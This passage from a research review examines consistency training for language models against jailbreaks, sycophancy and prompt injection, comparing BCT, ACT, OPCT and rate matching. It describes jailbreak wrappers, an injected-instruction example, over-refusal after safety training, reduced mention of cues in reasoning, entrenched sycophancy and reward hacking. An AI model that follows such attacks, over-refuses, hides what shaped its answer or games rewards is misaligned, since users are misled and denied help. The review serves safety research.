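where yₜ is token number t of the saved reply. Nobody has to write the reply or know whether it is right. If the model thinks that 2+2 is 3, BCT teaches it to keep answering 3, so the method preserves mistakes as well as good answers. It can also have mixed effects on bad habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training made some of the bad behaviour rarer but made sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, worse.

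**Activation consistency training (ACT)**, which Irpan and colleagues developed, works on the model's activations before it starts to reply. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(x̃) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x)‖²

where hₜ,ₗ is the trained model's activations at token t and layer l, and h⁰ₜ,ₗ is the original model's. Irpan and colleagues first tried the idea without training, by copying activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped one. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

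The average covers only the tokens the two prompts share at the end. In the example, these are "What is 2+2?" and the markers that close the prompt. The words about the expert have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and training became unstable when the team tried to match activations at every position. If the added text comes last, the prompts share only the closing markers, so ACT has fewer tokens to train on. Gautam, Shah and colleagues point out that activation methods get no training signal when an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A transformer computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without those words.

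**On-policy consistency training (OPCT)** comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model grades each token of that answer as if it were a reply to the clean prompt. The grade is

δₜ = log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

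where p is the trained model's probability and p₀ is the frozen copy's. Suppose the remark about the expert leads the model to give "5" a probability of 60%, while the copy, which sees only the question, gives it 1%. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes "5" less likely. If both give a token the same probability, δ is zero and the token needs no correction. The average total of δ over the model's own replies is the KL divergence between the model and its copy.

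BCT, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce a saved reply word for word. The model could have phrased that reply in many ways, so part of the training teaches it to copy one arbitrary wording. Training many times on a small set of saved replies can change much more than the model's reaction to the added text.

### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

To train models to resist jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added adversarial text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They paired each original request with its altered version and kept only the pairs where the model had refused the original but answered the altered version. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

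On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. The table gives percentages and averages ClearHarm with a second set of jailbreaks. It also averages XSTest with harmless WildJailbreak prompts that imitate the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success: untrained | BCT | ACT | Harmless prompts answered: untrained | BCT | ACT |
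|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 27.0 | 57.8 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 14.7 | 47.5 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 5.7 | 38.1 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 |

After BCT, the share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest and from 98.1% to 73.1% on WildJailbreak. The drop was larger on the WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks. Gemini seems to have learned to treat jailbreak wrappers as a reason to refuse, because a model that had learned to ignore them would still answer the harmless requests inside.

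The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the two tests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether Gemini had refused. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 79% of a sample chosen to be difficult. Still, strong protection didn't always require a loss as large as Gemini's. With BCT, the Gemma models lost only three to five points, and attacks on the two Gemma 2 models succeeded only about 10% of the time.

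Irpan and colleagues give several reasons why Gemini's loss of helpfulness could be smaller in practice. They didn't use the standard remedy for over-refusal, which is to include training examples of harmless requests that look harmful. They also chose among training runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, which stays low if either one is low. Gemini started out much weaker on safety, so this rule favoured runs that made it safer. For example, a model that resists 94% of attacks and answers 76% of harmless prompts scores 84, while one that resists 62% and answers 88% scores 73. Some of the BCT runs they passed over improved Gemini's safety less but also reduced its helpfulness less.

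### Replies that were all refusals

Every saved reply in the jailbreak training was a refusal. A model could therefore fit the data equally well by learning to ignore the wrapper or by learning to refuse any request in a similar wrapper, but only the first would let it answer wrapped harmless requests. Yu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral showed that training on refusals can increase over-refusal even without adversarial perturbations.

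Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers would only partly solve the problem if BCT handled them in the usual way. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe in the voice of a pirate. BCT would treat the pirate voice as part of the wrapper and train the model to give the plain recipe. The model would stop refusing such requests but would also ignore the instruction to write like a pirate. For harmless prompts, the model should instead learn from a good reply to the whole wrapped prompt.

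ACT seems to preserve more of a model's response to a wrapper than BCT does. In one test, Gemini received a jailbreak prompt with instructions to play a boastful expert and explain how to extract a drug ingredient. After BCT, Gemini gave a standard refusal. After ACT, it stayed in character, warned about the dangers and left out the extraction steps. Irpan and colleagues report that replies like this were more common after ACT, but ACT also stopped far fewer attacks than BCT.

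The same two methods did little harm when the saved replies were ordinary answers. To reduce sycophancy, the team trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong option. After BCT, Gemini resisted the user's suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Its accuracy on MMLU questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1%, while all four Gemma models became slightly more accurate. Since the suggestions were always wrong, these scores don't show whether the models would still accept a correct one.

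The source of the replies mattered much more. When the team trained Gemini on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. This training also aimed to make Gemini ignore the user's suggestion, so the additional loss came from the replies. But older replies weren't always worse. In the jailbreak experiment, Gemini answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after BCT (87.5% against 73.1%), though it also resisted fewer attacks.

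Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much, and that attention to detail may have suffered more than their data suggest. Their tests would probably have missed such a decline, because MMLU questions contain few instructions to overlook, and the judge for harmless prompts checked only whether the model had refused, not whether it had done what the user asked.

### Instructions, mathematics and science after training

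Han and colleagues ran broader tests. They trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and role-play jailbreaks of those requests, using either BCT or OPCT. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model followed every IFEval instruction, and its accuracy on GPQA and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
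| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.5% on GPQA. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options, so the model usually failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues also report that it refused far more harmless requests after BCT than after OPCT.

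OPCT did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b, which lost 2 points on MATH-500, 5 on GPQA and 12 on IFEval. But Qwen3 8B lost about 20 points on both MATH-500 and GPQA, which is more than the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. All three models also became worse at following instructions, by 8 to 16 points.

Training against sycophancy caused smaller losses here too. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. An earlier batch of BCT data for this model included replies that had hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning. Training on these replies taught the model to skip its reasoning, and it collapsed. Removing them, as Han and colleagues did, prevented the collapse. The cut-off replies were therefore enough to cause it, regardless of what the model had learned about users' suggestions.

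### Resistance to attackers who adapt

Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks, which had succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the models without this training. Han and colleagues then trained a separate model to attack each defended model and gave the attacker 40 attempts at each harmful request.

Their paper gives conflicting results for BCT in this test. According to the abstract, BCT stopped 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, 87% succeeded. The main text gives an average success rate of 5%. The appendix is the best guide because it lists each model separately and its percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 83 requests tested. In the appendix, the attacker succeeded on 14 requests against Qwen3 4B after BCT (16.9%), 10 against Qwen3 8B (12.0%) and none against gpt-oss-20b. After OPCT, the attacker succeeded on one request against Qwen3 8B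 and none against the other two models. Without either defence, the attacker succeeded on at least 94% of requests.

### Learning to answer as if text were present

Han and colleagues also used OPCT in reverse, to train models to mention safety risks without a reminder. The frozen copy's prompt contains a parent's request for a recipe and a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model being trained is given only the request, so it learns to answer as if the safety fact were in its prompt.

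Han and colleagues tested for over-refusal with harmless questions on related topics. Two models scored at least as well after training as before, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The score depends on how many safety facts the model can handle without giving one-sentence refusals to the related questions. A model that refused two of every 100 questions about each fact would score only 0.78. Llama's decline could therefore come from a small number of refusals, and Han and colleagues attribute it to a few facts. The decline is also weak evidence about the side effects of training models to ignore added text, since this training taught the model to supply missing information.

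### Fresh replies under matched conditions

The comparison between BCT and OPCT doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from fresh replies. In the jailbreak experiments, BCT used a learning rate ten times OPCT's and repeated the saved replies five to nine times.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, using a related kind of safety training, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They trained five reasoning models with two methods, using prompts from the same collection, the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the data. One method trained each model on replies it had generated in advance. The other graded replies the model generated during training against a frozen copy of the model, which had extra instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones.

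The five models' average score on tests of mathematics, science and programming was 68.3% before training, 64.8% after training on saved replies and 67.9% after training on fresh ones. Fresh replies avoided most of the loss, and the models also became slightly safer on average. The refusal rate for harmless WildJailbreak prompts was on average six percentage points lower than after training on saved replies, but for Qwen3 1.7B it rose from 8% to 21%.

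Average test scores differed here by about three points, whereas gpt-oss-20b scored more than 50 points higher after OPCT than after BCT on each of Han and colleagues' tests. Much of that larger gap probably came from BCT's higher learning rate, the repetition of saved replies and the lack of harmless examples in the training data.

### Keeping the answer constant but not the explanation

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, separated the effect of consistency from that of fine-tuning by training a control model alongside ordinary BCT. Both prompts in each of the control's training pairs were clean, so it received the same kind of training but had no added text to ignore.

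The training data included 2,048 ordinary instructions and 2,048 consistency examples, and accuracy on questions without added text stayed about the same after training. But Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b had answered only 13% and 11% of those questions correctly before training, so this test could have missed a loss of ability.

The consistency training did have one side effect. When a cue had changed a model's answer to the one the cue suggested, the model mentioned the cue less often after BCT than before. The control models mentioned cues about as often as before. BCT discourages mentioning cues because the saved replies to clean prompts never refer to them. A user who reads the model's reasoning is then less likely to learn what influenced the answer.

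Imran and colleagues avoided most of this by keeping only the final answer constant. Their method, rate matching, asks the model each question many times with and without the cue. Each reply to the version with the cue earns a reward of

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p and p₀ are the shares of replies that choose the suggested answer with and without the cue, and T is 1 if this reply chooses it and 0 if not. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, choosing the suggested answer earns −0.21 and choosing another earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the cue.

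Rate matching reduced how often the models followed kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, by at least as much as BCT did, without making the models significantly less likely to mention those cues. This supports the view that the side effects depend on which differences training marks as irrelevant. BCT marks both the cue's effect on the answer and the model's comments about the cue as irrelevant, while rate matching marks only the effect.

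### How much of the cost comes from the invariance

The best evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, because BCT and OPCT made it about equally resistant to jailbreaks. The adaptive attacker failed against both versions. OPCT avoided 97% of BCT's loss on MATH-500, 92% on GPQA and 81% on IFEval. At least that much of the loss came from how BCT trained the model, since OPCT produced about the same resistance without it.

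For Qwen3 8B, OPCT avoided a smaller share of BCT's loss, about half on GPQA but almost none on MATH-500 or IFEval. The loss that remains after OPCT is an upper limit on how much the invariance itself lowers scores, because OPCT also taught the models to refuse and gave them no harmless examples. Better training might reduce the loss further.

BCT lowered Qwen3 4B's IFEval score by 39 points but its mathematics and science scores by less than two, and OPCT produced a milder version of the same pattern. This could mean that the model learned to ignore instructions, but IFEval's counts of individual instructions suggest that it may instead have refused or given broken replies. Before training, the model failed 16% of prompts but only 11% of instructions, since failing a prompt often meant missing just one of its instructions. OPCT raised the prompt failure rate by 16 points and the instruction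 failure rate by 15. For gpt-oss-20b, the increases were 12 and 17 points. The new failures therefore tended to involve most of a prompt's instructions at once, as a refusal or broken reply would.

If refusals explain most of these failures, adding harmless examples to the training should prevent many of them. The invariance itself would then account for only a small part of the measured losses. But none of these studies tested directly for the problem Irpan and colleagues warned about, in which a model still answers but overlooks a detail of the request.

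## Whether models trained to resist cues still accept good information

If every cue in a test is misleading, a model can pass either by judging each cue well or by ignoring them all. Tests that count changed answers have a related problem, because some changes are improvements. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 cases flagged by SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, and found that nine were valid corrections.

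### Measuring selectivity

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured how often models follow harmful and helpful cues. For harmful cues, they took the questions a model got right on its own, suggested a wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. For helpful cues, they took the questions the model got wrong, suggested the correct option and counted how often it then gave the right answer. The harmful drop and the helpful drop are how far these rates fall after training.

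Training counts as selective here if it makes the model follow harmful cues less often by at least five percentage points, and the drop for helpful cues is no more than half as large. The table shows invented results for two models that start out the same, with 100 questions for each kind of cue.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong cue | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Follows a correct cue | 80 | 70 | 20 |
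| Harmful drop | – | 45 | 45 |
| Helpful drop | – | 10 | 60 |
| Helpful drop ÷ harmful drop | – | 0.22 | 1.33 |

A test with only wrong cues would give the two models the same score, but only model A is selective.

A model can't accept every correct cue and reject every wrong one when the cues contain no evidence, as with "I believe the answer is B". It can only compare the cue with its own estimate of how likely each answer is. If it rates B and C about equally likely and D unlikely, it can reasonably accept a suggestion of C and reject a suggestion of D. If it rates every answer equally likely, it can't tell a correct cue from a wrong one.

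### Four methods on the same data

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training. Each trains the model to keep something the same with and without the cue: its replies (BCT), its activations (ACT), how often it chooses the suggested option (rate matching), or how much attention each head places on each part of the question (attention consistency training, or AttCT). All four used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them.

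The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. Every method made both models follow wrong suggestions less often. Llama's rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%, depending on the method. Accuracy without a cue fell by at most five percentage points.

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, the test used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. The cue then suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose the suggested option when the cue came before the answer options. The last column gives the ratio of the helpful drop to the harmful drop over all cue positions.

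| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 1.36 |
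| Llama, rate matching | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 1.24 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Across the eight rows, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues. The ratio of 3.55 for Llama with BCT is an unstable outlier because the harmful drop was only four points.

Ratios above 1 slightly overstate the problem because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so the rate for correct cues could drop by more. When each drop is measured as a proportion of the original rate, the ratios are between 0.84 and 1.06, apart from the same outlier. That range is still far above 0.5. Gemma with rate matching showed the best sign of telling correct cues from wrong ones, since it still followed 11% of the correct cues and only 4% of the wrong ones.

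Gupta and colleagues predicted that every method would make both models follow correct cues less, and this held in every training run. They hadn't planned to compare the sizes of the decreases, so those results are exploratory.

The result isn't surprising, because all the training objectives reach their minimum when the model ignores the cue. On 144 of the 239 questions with correct cues, BCT trained Gemma to repeat an original answer that disagreed with the cue. It did the same with Llama on 114.

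Some of the change in Gemma did not come from learning to ignore cues. Training it on the same replies with the cues removed still produced about half of BCT's drop in following harmful cues and just under half of its drop in following helpful ones. The same control training made Llama follow cues more often than before.

### Where the cue comes in the prompt

Every training cue came before the question. The next table shows the percentage by which each method reduced harmful-cue following when the researchers moved the cue.

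| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
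| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, rate matching | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

The protection mostly disappeared when the cue came after the answer options, except for Llama with rate matching. Gemma's figures for rate matching overstate its resistance because the trained model tended to answer D, which looks like resistance to any cue that names another letter. Corrected for this, rate matching reduced how often Gemma followed harmful cues by only 18% when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end. New wordings of the cue made much less difference than new positions.

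These models had therefore learned to give less weight to suggestions in roughly the position where they had seen them in training. They did not discount suggestions everywhere, and they were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When the researchers varied the position of the cues in BCT training, the protection extended to the end of the prompt, but correct cues lost even more influence. For Gemma, the drop for correct cues grew from 38 to 67 percentage points.

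The team also checked whether training had removed the mechanism through which cues affect the answer. Earlier research had found a few attention heads that carry much of a cue's effect. The researchers gave each model a prompt with a cue, but replaced these heads' activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. If training had removed this mechanism, the replacement would correct few of the errors that cues still caused. In the trained models, it corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, compared with 65% in the original Llama and 82% in the original Gemma. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

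For ACT and AttCT, the change was mainly in layers before these heads. Copying the trained attention weights from either of two blocks of those layers into the original model reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement. The methods seem to reduce the signal that reaches the heads without giving the model a way to check whether the signal is right.

### Targets that allow for a correct cue

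If consistency training suppresses good suggestions because its targets ignore them, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to BCT. In one, they assumed that the cue is right with probability r and updated the model's original probabilities accordingly. If p₀(a) is the original probability of option a, and there are K options, the new probability is proportional to

p₀(a) · r if the cue names a, and p₀(a) · (1 − r)/(K − 1) if it doesn't

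They then drew the training answer from these new probabilities. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and r is 0.8. A cue for the second option raises its probability from 30% to 84%, and a cue for the least likely option raises its probability from 10% to 57%. The training would therefore often teach the model to follow a poor suggestion.

The other change used the answer key. The researchers kept the model's own answer if it was right, corrected it if only the cue was right, and dropped the question if both were wrong.

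Neither change made the training selective. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced harmful-cue following by 30 points and helpful-cue following by 38. The drops were 19 and 28 points with r = 0.8, and 23 and 24 points with the answer key, so both changes mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of cue. On Llama, neither change clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

These experiments used small models that answered with a single letter without reasoning first, and the results may depend heavily on that. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting its own mistakes rise and fall together. With longer replies they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. BCT and rate matching were also meant for models that reason before answering. A larger model that reasons first might treat a suggestion as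 a reason to recheck its answer, which the models in this study could not do.

### When the user supplies evidence

Ignoring a bare opinion is less serious than ignoring evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user merely suggested another, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note. They then trained four small models to keep their correct answers under pressure, using preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another.

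On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama 3.1 8B abandon correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct its mistakes 54 points less often after reading the evidence. The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence.

The same Llama model didn't show this loss on questions about obscure people and works, where its rate of yielding fell by 42 points and its rate of using evidence rose by 10. Training on both goals at once helped further, but it still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads were involved in yielding and in using evidence, which may explain why it's hard to change one without changing the other.

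*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two of Anthropic's current models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 78%. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus was also less likely to revise its answer when the revision was warranted. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that training against sycophancy caused this difference. It does show that a low sycophancy score can be misleading, because the model may also fail to revise its answer when it should. Gupta and colleagues also cite SycoBench-600, a 2026 benchmark by Debu Sinha that tests whether deployed assistants accept valid corrections and reject wrong ones.

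### Teaching a model when to change its answer

Training on both resistance and acceptance can work better than training on resistance alone. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, explored several possible replies at each turn, and scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. They then trained models on pairs of better and worse replies, half from cases where the model should hold firm and half from cases where it should give way.

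Asking the original Llama 3.1 70B "Are you sure?" cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%. The accuracy of a version trained only to resist hardly changed when it was challenged, but it was only 44% to begin with and varied widely between training runs. The balanced model's accuracy was 73% both before and after the challenge.

In a mixed test, the other speaker was right half the time, so a model that always or never changed its answer would score about 50%. The three original models averaged 49%, and balanced training raised the average to 64%. The trained models tended to switch when they already assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to their own. This makes them modestly selective, even when the other speaker gives no evidence.

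In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts containing cues that were right exactly half the time, such as a claim that 90% of people chose a given option. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a bonus if it had resisted a wrong cue, but no bonus for agreeing with a correct one. It lost points for following a wrong cue or rejecting a correct one. Following the cues therefore gained the model nothing on average.

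The balance between correct and wrong cues in training mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B only on wrong cues, it kept its original answer 84% of the time when given a wrong cue, instead of 64%. But when the cue was correct, it kept its answer 71% of the time instead of 90%. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever option the cue named.

Training with balanced cues raised accuracy from 70% to 83% under wrong claims of popular support and from 84% to 92% under correct ones. Part of this was general improvement, since accuracy without a cue also rose from 77% to 84%. Compared with no cue, a wrong claim lowered accuracy by seven points before training and one point afterwards, while a correct claim raised it by about seven points both times. The model therefore seemed to resist wrong claims while still using correct ones. But claims of expert support, which weren't in the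 training, showed the opposite pattern. A wrong one lowered accuracy by four points before training and nine afterwards, and the benefit of a correct one shrank from about five points to about three. Wang and colleagues were aiming for a model whose answer doesn't depend on the cue at all, so any selectivity was a by-product.

### Giving the model a reason to trust a source

A model can be more selective if the prompt contains information about the source. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, gave Qwen2.5 7B questions with two possible answers, then added a source that asserted the opposite of the model's answer and stated how often it was right. If the model's confidence in its own answer is p and the source is right with probability r, the odds that the model is correct become

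[p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − r) / r]

The odds that the model's original answer is right fall below 1 when the source's reliability (r) is greater than the model's confidence in that answer (p), so the model should change its answer only then. A source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%.

Yang and Yeung first tried ordinary preference training, which rewarded the model for resisting pressure without reasons and accepting reasoned testimony, but ignored whether the source was reliable. As they gave more weight to acceptance, the share of reliable sources the model followed rose from 0% to 97%, and the share of useless ones it rejected fell from 85% to 0%. No setting produced a model that could tell reliable sources from useless ones. The original model could do this to some extent, following 67% of reliable sources and rejecting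 52% of useless ones, so the training removed an ability the model already had.

They then trained the model on examples that covered many combinations of confidence and reliability. It made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. It switched answers at a reliability of about 0.75 when its confidence was 60%, and at about 0.89 when its confidence was 90%. It also learned to discount prestige. When a "senior expert" had a stated accuracy of 50%, the model kept its own answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training.

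Training the model just to imitate the right decisions achieved only 50%. BCT also trains by imitation, which may be one reason Gupta and colleagues' altered versions of it failed. Their cues also didn't indicate how reliable the person making the suggestion was, so the model had less information for judging the suggestion.

The learned rule worked for reliability stated as a percentage, even though the training used only decimals, but it did not work for phrases such as "about 3 of 4 comparable cases". The model also relied on the source's description of itself rather than a separate record of the source's accuracy, so a dishonest source could mislead it by claiming to be reliable. *Resist and Update* (2026), by the same researchers, describes an attempt to achieve similar selectivity without retraining, by adjusting a model's activations as it answers.

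### Faults that training can entrench

Consistency training can preserve a model's unwanted behaviors as well as its wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. On average, ACT increased this sycophancy by 19 percentage points and BCT by 10, though the BCT result could be due to chance.

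This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that both methods reduced sycophancy, but the starting models probably explain the difference. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chatbots, whose replies to clean prompts were rarely sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic replies even to clean prompts, so training them to match those replies reinforced the sycophancy. Across several kinds of consistency training, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in the version already trained as an assistant.

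Other faults became rarer, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), which fell by 55 points with ACT and 48 with BCT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviors that vary from one prompt to another and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking differed widely. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards.

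### How far a hint resembles an instruction

Suppose a hospital clerk tells a model, "I think this patient waited three hours." The model should check the records, which may show otherwise. If the clerk instead writes, "List the patients who waited over three hours," the instruction itself doesn't need checking, because the clerk decides what the list should contain. A model could therefore learn to doubt the clerk's claims and still follow every instruction. But both are short pieces of text that should affect the response, and training a model to treat one kind as irrelevant may also affect how it treats the other.

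In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested both kinds of response in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Their training prompts included a system prompt that pushed the model to say something false, for example by telling it to agree with the user. They trained each model to reason and answer as it had without that pressure, which is essentially BCT.

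The paper's own method, PACT, made two changes. First, the model's reasoning began with a statement that pressure was present and would not affect the answer. Second, the training included harmless system prompts that set a format, assigned a persona or told the model to keep a secret, along with the original model's replies. The table shows the results in percent, except those for secrets.

| | QwQ: before | BCT-like | PACT | R1: before | BCT-like | PACT |
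|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| System-prompt instructions followed | 94.2 | 74.8 | 93.6 | 82.4 | 54.8 | 81.4 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 | 72.3 |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 52.8 |

The BCT-like training made both models much worse at following legitimate instructions. Before the training, QwQ always obeyed a system prompt that banned commas; afterwards, it obeyed only 20% of the time. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not reveal the problem, since scores barely changed. Scores fell less on IFEval, which puts its instructions in the user's message. The models seem to have learned to disregard the part of the prompt where the pressure had appeared, much as Gupta and colleagues' models discounted suggestions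 in a particular position.

This is some of the clearest evidence that training a model to ignore added text can make it ignore instructions. The damage is avoidable, though, since PACT removed nearly as much deception while keeping instruction following close to its original level. Most of the recovery came from the harmless system prompts. Adding them to the BCT-like training restored instruction following on both models and most of the secret-keeping, whereas adding only the acknowledgement restored much less.

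Yet PACT did not restore agreement with users who were right. On questions that QwQ could answer without help, its agreement with correct users fell from 95% to 91%. On questions it couldn't answer, agreement with correct users fell from 82% to 30%, and agreement with false suggestions fell from 58% to 4%. The model had largely stopped agreeing with users on questions it couldn't answer itself, and whether that is a loss depends on how often users are right.

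A model can thus become much less likely to accept hints while following instructions about as well as before. Gupta and colleagues' results don't imply that consistency training makes models disobey instructions. However, some messages are harder to classify as hints or instructions. If the clerk writes, "No, the clinic closed at five that day," the clerk is both making a claim about the world and asking the model to redo the summary on that basis.

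## Prompt-injection training, few-shot examples and later instructions

Suppose the hospital clerk asks for a summary of a patient's email, and the email contains the sentence "List tomorrow's appointments." The model may mention that sentence in the summary but shouldn't carry it out. If the clerk types the same sentence, the model should obey it. Training against prompt injection therefore has to teach the model to follow instructions from one source and ignore them from another, even when the wording is identical.

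### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) gave the model separate channels for instructions and data. Their software marks each channel with special tokens and removes those tokens from outside text, so an outsider can't fake the boundary. They then trained the model on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged, and in the other half they added an instruction from another example to the end of any data. If the instruction asks for a recipe and the data is "Omelette", the altered data might read "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?", and the model still learns to give the recipe.

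Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also trained the model away from the wrong answer. A language model has so many possible replies that making the recipe more likely does little to make the answer about yoga less likely. If x is the altered prompt, y⁺ the recipe and y⁻ the answer about yoga, the loss is

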